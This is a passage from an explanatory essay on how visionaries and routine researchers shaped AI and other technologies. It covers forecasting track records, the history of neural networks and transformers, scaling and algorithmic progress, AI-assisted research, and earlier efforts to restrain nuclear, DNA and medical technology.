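| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7 and 24.6 per cent, the same figures as in Longterm Wiki's summary of the Institute's work. The four results are less independent than they look, because faster-than-expected progress in language models affected all of them. The superforecasters may have relied too much on their usual assumption that things change slowly, which works well for questions about elections and wars.

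The Institute later set up a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and government. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carried a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance by 2040 but only 10 per cent by 2027. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81 per cent by 2040, and the most cautious quarter gave 30 per cent or less.

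Company leaders expected much faster progress than the experts did. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the heads of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, whereas the average expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave the fastest of the Institute's scenarios for 2030 only a 23 per cent chance. The two forecasts are hard to compare because the Institute had asked its experts to predict how the panel would later judge the state of AI. It also had to correct its first description of the answer, as replies to its *Introducing LEAP* explain. "Human-level" is ambiguous too. By the end of 2026 AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but it still failed at much ordinary professional work.

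AI researchers' forecasts have changed quickly. When the research project AI Impacts surveyed them in 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the survey a year later, that date had moved forward to 2047.

Some people who worried about AI also made forecasts that were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need and when someone could afford it. Luu quotes the report as giving a more than 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50 per cent chance by 2055. He objects that the answer depended heavily on future computer prices, which people without deep knowledge of chips had guessed. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

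Other risk-focused writers expected an earlier date. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities then surge. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a yearly survey that partly tracks whether the world is moving towards this scenario. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research, so the first part of the forecast looks accurate. The scenario's most dramatic events are not due until 2027 or later.

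These groups mostly answered different questions, so we can't rank all of them. On the questions they shared, the subject experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, and the people who expected rapid progress have generally done best so far. From the 1950s to the 1990s, however, such people did worst. Discounting their forecasts would have worked well for most of AI's history but badly since 2020.

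### Foresight, influence and action

A correct forecast doesn't show that the forecaster influenced the technology. Clarke described relay satellites in 1945, but the engineers who built the first one in a 24-hour orbit had not heard of his proposal when they started work. Accurate forecasts may even be a sign that the forecaster was not needed. Kahn and Wiener's most accurate forecasts were about computers and communication, where many companies were already improving the technology and would have continued without Kahn and Wiener's book about the year 2000.

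Some forecasts affect how technology develops. The semiconductor industry published roadmaps of how fast chips should improve, and Luu recalls that companies raced to beat them. The roadmaps worked as targets because the companies already had the factories, engineers and customers they needed to meet them.

Even a correct forecast does not always tell people what to do. In the 1990s, Microsoft's leaders foresaw that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system, and they saw how they might lose control of the internet as a result. Microsoft was one of the richest companies in the world, but it still could not prevent this loss.

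An organisation with less money also has to get the timing right. Suppose it can pay for five years of work, and a technology is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 25 years. If it starts at once, it has only a one in five chance of still operating when the technology arrives. It could wait for clearer signs, but then it might have too little time to prepare.

A visionary group may also prepare for the wrong version of the technology. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1969 poll in which most of his colleagues expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years, a range that may well be right. They also broadly agreed that hardware was not the main obstacle, but Gwern estimates that their machines were at least a million times too weak. Someone who had believed them and worked on AI safety would probably have studied programs with hand-written rules, and much of that work would be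 of little use for today's models, which learn from enormous amounts of data.

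## Who produced modern artificial intelligence?

Today's AI models descend from neural networks, which most AI researchers had given up on by the early 1970s. A neural network consists of many simple units. Each multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes a number on to other units. Training compares the network's answers with the right ones and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

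A network that can write essays and computer programs also needs fast chips, huge amounts of data, a design that makes good use of both, and funding. Visionaries provided some of these, and people with ordinary jobs provided the rest, mostly without having in mind general AI (AGI), which can reason across a wide range of subjects as people can.

### The researchers who persisted

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, built an early neural network in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a proof that networks with only one layer of adjustable weights can't do some very simple tasks, such as detecting whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with more layers can do these tasks, but hardly anyone knew how to train them, and most funders lost interest.

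The solution, backpropagation, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in the final answer by working backwards through the layers. Several people found it independently. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the mathematics in 1970, Paul Werbos suggested using it for neural networks in 1974, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it around 1985. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. Researchers would still have had the method if Hinton had never taken up the subject.

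It is less clear whether researchers would have kept using neural networks. By the late 1990s, other statistical methods worked better on the small datasets of the time and had a clearer theory behind them, so ambitious students tended to choose those. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research agreed to fund a small programme on neural computation, which Hinton led from Toronto. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were members. The modest grant paid for regular meetings and kept a scattered group in touch. As late as 2012, reviewers for a leading computer-vision conference rejected a neural-network paper from LeCun's group that reported record results.

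These researchers were visionaries in roughly the way Karikó was. They kept working on an unpopular approach, but they held university posts and produced results that others could check. They also had a product, networks LeCun had built at Bell Laboratories that were reading perhaps a tenth of American cheques by about 2000. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who did not belong to the Canadian programme, also worked on neural networks. In 1997 they published the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which became the standard design for speech and text.

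More than one group contributed to the breakthrough in image recognition. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won a contest in reading traffic signs with a neural network that made fewer mistakes than people did. The turning point came in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a similar network in a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Within months Google had paid $44 million for the three men's new company, which had no products.

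*AI Generations* (2025) says the events of 2012 would have been impossible without the algorithms of earlier decades. If everyone working on neural networks had quit in the 1990s, somebody would probably have tried them again once chips and data were good enough, because backpropagation was in the textbooks. But very few experienced people would have been available to build on the result, and the delay might have been five years or more.

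### Chips for games and pictures from the web

A graphics chip draws a video game by doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple arithmetic repeated many times, so the same chips suit it well. Gamers had paid for the chips' development. In 2007 Nvidia, the leading maker, released software that let scientists use its chips for other calculations. In 2009 researchers at Stanford University reported training some networks up to 70 times faster on graphics chips than on an ordinary processor. Krizhevsky trained the winning network of 2012 on two gaming cards in five or six days; at a seventieth of that speed, training would have taken about a year.

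The photographs came from ImageNet, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began in 2007. Her team gathered pictures from the web and paid tens of thousands of people online to label them, eventually collecting more than 14 million. Li belonged to an established field, but colleagues doubted the project and she struggled to get grants for it. She prioritized data before most of her field did, so ImageNet was not purely routine work.

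Anyone could enter the yearly contest based on ImageNet and see from one number whether a new idea had helped. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a distinctive feature of AI is that researchers use the same scores to judge systems and to improve them. Performance can therefore rise quickly without a good theory of why the systems work, and many teams can contribute small improvements without agreeing on a distant goal.

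### The transformer

By 2016 Google was using LSTMs to translate text. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a summary of what it has read, so it can't process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth. This makes poor use of a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once. In June 2017 eight researchers, nearly all at Google, published a design called the transformer, which processes all the words of a training text at the same time. They tested it mainly on translation, where it beat the best previous systems after three and a half days of training on eight chips.

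The transformer relies on a calculation called attention. For each word, the model produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores the word's query against the key of every word in the text, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The word's new representation is the average of all the values, using those weights. Suppose the word is "bank", and the only words it is compared with are "river", which scores 2, and "the", which scores 0. The weights would be e²/(e² + e⁰), or 0.88, for "river" and 0.12 for "the". The new representation of "bank" would then come mostly from the value for "river", which helps the model interpret "bank" as the side of a river.

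Google had a commercial reason to want better translation, so the transformer is a strong case for routine research. A month before the transformer paper, Facebook researchers published a competing translation system that also avoided word-by-word reading, though with a different design. The attention mechanism that the transformer relies on came from Bengio's laboratory in Montreal in 2014. Somebody else would very probably have found a design that used the chips equally well, perhaps within two or three years, but it might not have been the transformer.

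### Companies founded to build general AI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated aim of solving intelligence, language that serious researchers rarely used then. They found an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of AI. DeepMind had no significant product when Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Two years later its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

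OpenAI's founders were partly reacting to that purchase. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later Altman proposed a laboratory with the mission to "create the first general AI". Musk's lawyers later filed the emails in his lawsuit against the company. OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion.

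Altman was a visionary, but he shared the routine view that the technology was coming anyway. He wanted to change who would control it. Many of the people who founded Anthropic in 2021 thought much the same about OpenAI, which they had just left. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had worried about AI for years, led the round that raised Anthropic's first $124 million.

DeepMind and OpenAI believed in general AI early on, but they did not start out knowing how to build it. DeepMind spent its first years mainly on programs that learned to play games. OpenAI also worked on games, and on a robot hand. OpenAI's language models began as a small project by one researcher, Alec Radford, who was training networks to predict the next piece of a text.

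### OpenAI's bet on scale

Radford and three colleagues put Google's transformer to this use in 2018 and called the result GPT. Google released its own transformer, BERT, that October. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes BERT as a reading model, which set records on eleven language tests but couldn't write a coherent paragraph. Such a model suited Google's search business well. People who wanted general AI found a model that writes more attractive, because it can attempt almost any task that can be put into words.

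OpenAI then made its models much larger. Sutskever, by then its chief scientist, had long believed that networks would keep improving as they grew. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. In January 2020 an OpenAI team that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, both later founders of Anthropic, reported that loss fell in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. A tenfold increase therefore cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing power. The relationship was so regular that OpenAI could predict how far the loss would fall with more computing power, and small reductions brought noticeable new abilities. Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu had found similar regularities in 2017, but Baidu did not build its strategy around them.

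| Date | Developer | Model | Parameters (adjustable weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI | GPT | 0.12 billion |
| October 2018 | Google | BERT | 0.34 billion |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Nvidia | Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | Google | T5 | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Turing-NLG | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 billion |

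Other companies were also building larger models. In the 16 months from BERT to Turing-NLG, the largest model in the table from outside OpenAI grew fiftyfold. At that rate, another company would have matched GPT-3 by about the end of 2020. This estimate probably understates OpenAI's importance, since Nvidia and Microsoft were building on its published work. Still, a Google team had made a model with 137 billion parameters in 2017, although it used only a small part of them for any one word. Without OpenAI, models like GPT-3 would probably have come one to three years later, and Google might have kept them inside its own products for longer.

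OpenAI couldn't pay for this with donations. In 2018 Musk, who had left its board, told its leaders that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget it. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which wanted customers for its data centres. Von Braun had similarly found a patron with more ordinary aims than his own. DeepMind had already found one by selling itself to Google, and Anthropic later relied on Amazon and Google.

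### How many declared general-AI projects mattered?

The histories of DeepMind and OpenAI are open to survivorship bias, but two surveys listed projects with the same goal before anyone knew which would succeed. The later one, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), identified 72 active projects in 37 countries. The first survey had found 45 projects in 2017. Using better search methods, the later survey revised that count to 70, of which 57 were still active in 2020.

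Two of the 72 (about 3 per cent), DeepMind and OpenAI, became frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models of their time. A few others, such as the laboratories of Baidu, Tencent and Microsoft, belonged to large companies that later released useful models. Most of the rest had little visible influence on the models of 2026. They included dozens of small firms, several academic programs that imitated human reasoning, and Cyc, whose staff had been writing common-sense facts by hand since 1984.

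A project's size was a much better guide than its ambition to whether it would produce leading AI models. Fitzgerald and colleagues name DeepMind and OpenAI among the four largest projects, and the largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. But the other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic efforts to simulate brains, and neither led to a leading AI model, because their large budgets and ambitious goals couldn't make up for an approach unsuited to that purpose.

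The companies behind the strongest models of 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which merged its main AI group into DeepMind in 2023. Anthropic did not exist at the time of the survey, but its founders came from OpenAI. Only a tiny share of the visionary projects succeeded, yet each of the three leading developers can be traced to one of them. This doesn't prove that the vision was necessary, because Google would have been a leading developer without DeepMind, and much of the work on the transformer took place at Google Brain, which is not among the 72 names.

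The researchers collected most of their data between June and September 2020, just after GPT-3 appeared, and concluded that the field had changed little since 2017. They counted projects and recorded their goals, which is little help in seeing which method has started to work.

### A few large steps or many small ones?

Algorithmic progress is the gain in AI capability that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computing power a newer method needs to match an older one. If a few large steps produced most of this progress, the people who took them may have been hard to replace, whereas hardly any individual mattered if it came from thousands of small improvements.

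The total gain in efficiency is very large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put the results of many tests on a single scale and found faster gains than earlier studies had. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives that estimate as about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company could match a three-year-old model with less than a two-hundredth of the computing power. Anthropic has described how algorithmic progress and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, expand what AI models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

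*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) attributes progress in modern AI largely to standard research and engineering. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find where such gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), replaced the parts of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the newer parts reduced the computing needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped, so the modern design was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains together.

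The researchers found the missing gains when they made the models larger. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
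| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each share is the logarithm of that gain divided by the logarithm of the total. For the transformer, this is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 5.86/8.12, which is 72 per cent. The second row refers to DeepMind's 2022 correction of OpenAI's 2020 formulas, which had led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text used to train them.

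By these figures, two steps account for 88 per cent of the gain, whereas Project Hindsight found dozens of modest events behind each weapon. A translation team at Google took the larger step. DeepMind, a visionary company, took the other by correcting an error made by another visionary company. Most of the translation team's 352-fold gain became available only after 2017, as companies spent more on training, so OpenAI's bet on scale greatly increased the value of Google's invention.

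The breakdown is uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and a small error in the trend would grow large when extrapolated to the scale of 2023. Researchers have also spent far more effort on tuning large transformers than large LSTMs. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and many small improvements that nobody tested could account for the difference.

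Better data is probably one of them. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The data improved because people copied more of the web and got better at filtering out rubbish, which is routine work. The two studies are compatible because Patel and Han's comparison starts two years after the transformer appeared. The transformer was one very large step, and improvement after it was mostly gradual.

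Small changes improve reliability as well as efficiency. Very large training runs tend to break down because numbers grow out of control or chips run out of memory. Patel and Han think the main value of the newer designs was to make large runs possible at all. OpenAI's bet would have failed without the many engineers who solved these problems one by one.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examines how much progress depended on particular companies. For the best-performing models, growth in scale alone accounts for more than the whole rise in scores. For small models that reach a fixed score, methods specific to one company and progress shared across the industry contribute about equally. If a company disappeared, its rivals would still have the shared progress but would lack that company's own methods, at least until others rediscovered them.

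### Does an ideology drive the pursuit of general AI?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres accept that visionaries matter, but see their influence as the problem. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) they argue that a set of related ideologies motivates the race to build general AI. The acronym covers seven beliefs and communities, including transhumanism (which favours enhancing people with technology), effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future). Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. They also object that nobody can test the safety of a system meant to do everything, and would prefer researchers to build tools for defined purposes.

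In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share unspoken assumptions, such as the belief that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan thinks Torres assumes that anyone who holds one of these beliefs must hold them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. An ideology that includes both men can't by itself explain why companies build general AI. Brennan also argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will naturally worry more about it than about climate change.

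Brennan mostly defends these movements against the charge that they are dangerous, which leaves open whether they caused the race. The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic supports Gebru and Torres's claim that they did. All three companies had founders who expected general AI when most scientists did not, and early investors from the circles that Gebru and Torres describe. The claim fits the rest of the history badly. Gamers paid for the chips, Google wanted better translations, and Microsoft wanted to sell computing. Fitzgerald and colleagues had a category for transhumanist goals, but the two most common stated goals were to benefit humanity and to advance knowledge. This is weak evidence, because a company may not publish its real motives.

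The ideology probably mattered most between 2010 and about 2020, when there was little money in general AI. After ChatGPT attracted 100 million users in early 2023, ordinary commercial motives were enough to keep companies developing it, and Google, Microsoft and Meta would have continued even if every transhumanist and longtermist had then left the industry.

### When AI does part of the research

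AI systems have recently taken over some of the routine work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By October, OpenAI's agents (models that work through a task on their own) were completing an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also gives success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that delivers models to users.

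The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether help from AI was speeding up progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's findings.

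The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast that year, when AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. OpenAI had begun training its models to reason through problems step by step, and Anthropic's later acceleration may instead have come from adopting the same technique.

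Reasoning training can't fully explain OpenAI's recent progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models at the end of pretraining, the stage before reasoning training, in which a model learns to predict text. The models' loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training. These figures alone can't show whether AI agents, better data or larger budgets were responsible for the faster decline.

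Automated research should help most with improvements that a system can test often and with little computing power. In data filtering, for example, an agent can train a small model on each version of the data and keep the version that works best. An invention like the transformer is a harder case. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in small experiments, so even an agent that thought of it might discard it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this problem, in which better algorithms bring no benefit until a company has enough computing power to use them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence would slow automated research but expects the effect to be small. He thinks companies probably measure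 their progress over a few months, too short a time for growing computing budgets to distort the result much.

People still choose the goals. OpenAI wrote that its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to enlarge or release a system. If agents do more of the engineering, a small group with an unusual goal will need fewer employees to pursue it, but it will still need a great deal of money. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, which would come to almost $6 million over 250 working days. The rocket clubs of the 1930s could test a small motor in a field, but a group of AI enthusiasts without a rich patron can't test an idea that works only at the largest scale.

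Until recently, building an AI that does AI research was a visionary goal. It no longer fits the definition, because it now has a market, an established field and official support. OpenAI plans to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to found a company for automating machine-learning research, with money and computing power from Google.

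## What have groups worried about dangerous technology tried?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected powerful AI to arrive whether or not they worked on it, so they decided to build it themselves. Other people who foresaw danger in a technology have tried secrecy, a voluntary pause, new rules or a public campaign. Their choice depended largely on who they thought would build the technology.

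| Effort | Who raised the alarm | Whom they expected to build the technology | What they tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1933–45 | A physicist, Leo Szilard | Physicists working for governments, above all Germany's | Secrecy, then a warning to the American president |
| Recombinant DNA, 1971–76 | The biologists doing the work | Themselves and their colleagues | A pause, then graded safety rules |
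| Bioethics, from the 1960s | Theologians, philosophers and other outsiders | Doctors and medical researchers | Expert advice for courts, governments and medical schools |
| The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), from 2000 | A few writers and programmers | At first themselves, later the AI companies | Designing safe AI, then mathematics, then a campaign for a halt |

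### Szilard and the chain reaction

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard soon thought of a way to do it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons would double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, each step takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 would take less than a millionth of a second.

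Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, without knowing which element would sustain one. The historian Spencer Weart writes that for more than five years Szilard was the only person concentrating on the problem. Szilard offered the patent to the British War Office, which saw no need for secrecy, and then to the Admiralty, which agreed to keep it secret. Katja Grace later studied his efforts for MIRI, which wanted lessons for its own work on AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of her conclusions, says it is unclear whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, and that the patent did neither.

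By December 1938 Szilard had almost given up, and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He did not know that two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had just split uranium atoms with neutrons. They were doing ordinary research on what uranium turns into when it absorbs a neutron, and had no interest in chain reactions.

Physicists in several countries immediately began to check whether splitting uranium released spare neutrons. Szilard, who feared a German bomb, asked them to keep their results secret. In March 1939 he and Edward Teller argued about secrecy with Enrico Fermi, who wanted to publish but agreed to accept the majority's decision. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had already sent its results to a journal. Szilard's allies asked the team to hold back its next paper, which estimated how many neutrons each split atom released. Joliot-Curie refused, partly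 because American newspapers had already reported similar work, and the paper was published in April. According to MIRI's summary, his decision to publish led several powers to start nuclear programmes.

Secrecy among independent laboratories fails as soon as one of them publishes. If each of ten laboratories has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do is only 35 per cent. Szilard was also asking his rivals to give up credit for a discovery that several of them were making within weeks of each other.

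Szilard had more success after the war began. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered, because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer printed papers on splitting uranium and warned Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

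Meanwhile Szilard had helped start the American project. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a bomb might be feasible, and Roosevelt set up a committee, which began with a grant of about $6,000. Grace found little evidence that this committee caused the project to speed up later. A British study did more to convince Washington in 1941, after two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had calculated that a bomb would need surprisingly little of the rarer form of uranium. The United States would therefore probably have built the bomb without Szilard, perhaps at about the same time.

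The essay *Are you really in a race?* argues that the scientists who urged America to build an atomic bomb quickly were wrong to think they were racing Germany, which had decided against a project on the scale of America's. By the time they could be sure of this, the army was in charge of the American project. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb before offering Japan public terms of surrender, but the petition never reached him.

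### Biologists pause their own work

The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA had an easier task, because most of the people they needed to persuade were colleagues with the same few funders. Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to put foreign genes into bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do similar experiments.

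In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with precautions graded by risk. These included physical measures, from ordinary clean laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made these precautions rules for the research it funded. For some riskier work, the rules required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to survive outside the laboratory and pass on the added DNA.

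The pause was short, and the biologists could lift it themselves. They left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier. They also kept most of the control, because Congress passed none of the several bills it considered. The National Institutes of Health relaxed most of its rules within a few years, after experiments suggested that the danger was much smaller than feared. We therefore don't know whether the pause prevented any harm, or whether it would have held for ten years against companies with money at stake. The pause did little to delay the technology, and in 1978 scientists working with the young company Genentech made human insulin in bacteria.

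### Outsiders take over medical ethics

American doctors could also have written their own rules, but mostly didn't. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles. Then heart transplants and other new treatments raised hard questions, as did the news that government researchers had left black men with syphilis untreated for decades in Tuskegee, Alabama. Theologians, philosophers and lawyers began to work on these questions full-time and called themselves bioethicists.

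Bioethicists had already done the work by the time government commissions and courts needed advice. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent required one, taught from textbooks written by bioethicists. A 1983 survey found ethics committees in about 4 per cent of larger hospitals, and two years later 60 per cent of hospitals had one, after a presidential commission had published a model law for setting them up. This history and these figures come from Luke Muehlhauser's study of young fields for Open Philanthropy.

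Muehlhauser estimates that private foundations and other early funders had spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics by the end of the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute that had 20 full-time scholars within three years. Muehlhauser thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, but that the funders did fairly obvious things and were lucky that so much came of them.

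A comparison with Europe suggests that the doctors' neglect mattered more than the money. European hospitals had the same new treatments, but European medical societies had kept their authority. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules for euthanasia with the legal authorities, and bioethicists played no major part. American bioethicists gained influence over medicine without inventing, banning or delaying a treatment, but this depended on doctors leaving a gap and on a scandal that made officials look for someone to fill it.

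### The plan for a small team to build safe AI

MIRI has tried more strategies than any of the other groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI says it first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such an AI safe.

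The institute still expected to build the AI. *The Plan to Singularity*, an early strategy document, relied on a private research team to write a "seed AI", a program that could improve its own code until it far surpassed people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to design a benevolent one. He wanted to keep the code private. He wrote on a mailing list that part-time volunteers might handle isolated pieces, but that everyone on the main team would need deep understanding and continuous creativity.

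People have recently disagreed about how seriously the institute meant this. One commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a 2025 discussion, spent years among its researchers and remembers them trying to solve the safety problem so that others could use the solution. Another commenter found a video, online by 2011, in which Yudkowsky says he is supposed to work out how to build a friendly AI and then build it: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The video settles the question for the early years, but not for later ones. Around 2016 the institute seems to have switched from designing an AI that would look after the whole world to designing a limited one for a single decisive task, such as stopping anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

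Supporters of the small team had three main arguments. First, the missing part of AI might be one or two mathematical insights, which a few brilliant people could find. Second, a program that improved itself would then do most of the remaining work. Third, a small team could be selected for honesty and caution, and could abandon an approach it could not show to be safe, whereas a company under competitive pressure would be tempted to carry on. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* proposed finding altruistic, trustworthy and determined candidates and trying them out for three months. Yudkowsky hoped to recruit winners of international mathematics competitions, because he thought nobody yet had the professional skills he needed.

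Sceptics replied that large organisations had produced almost every success in AI. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, combined more than 100 methods of analysing a question. Apple's assistant Siri drew on decades of government-funded research. Supporters answered that Watson had begun with two or three people, though they worked at IBM, which gave them far more help once the project looked promising.

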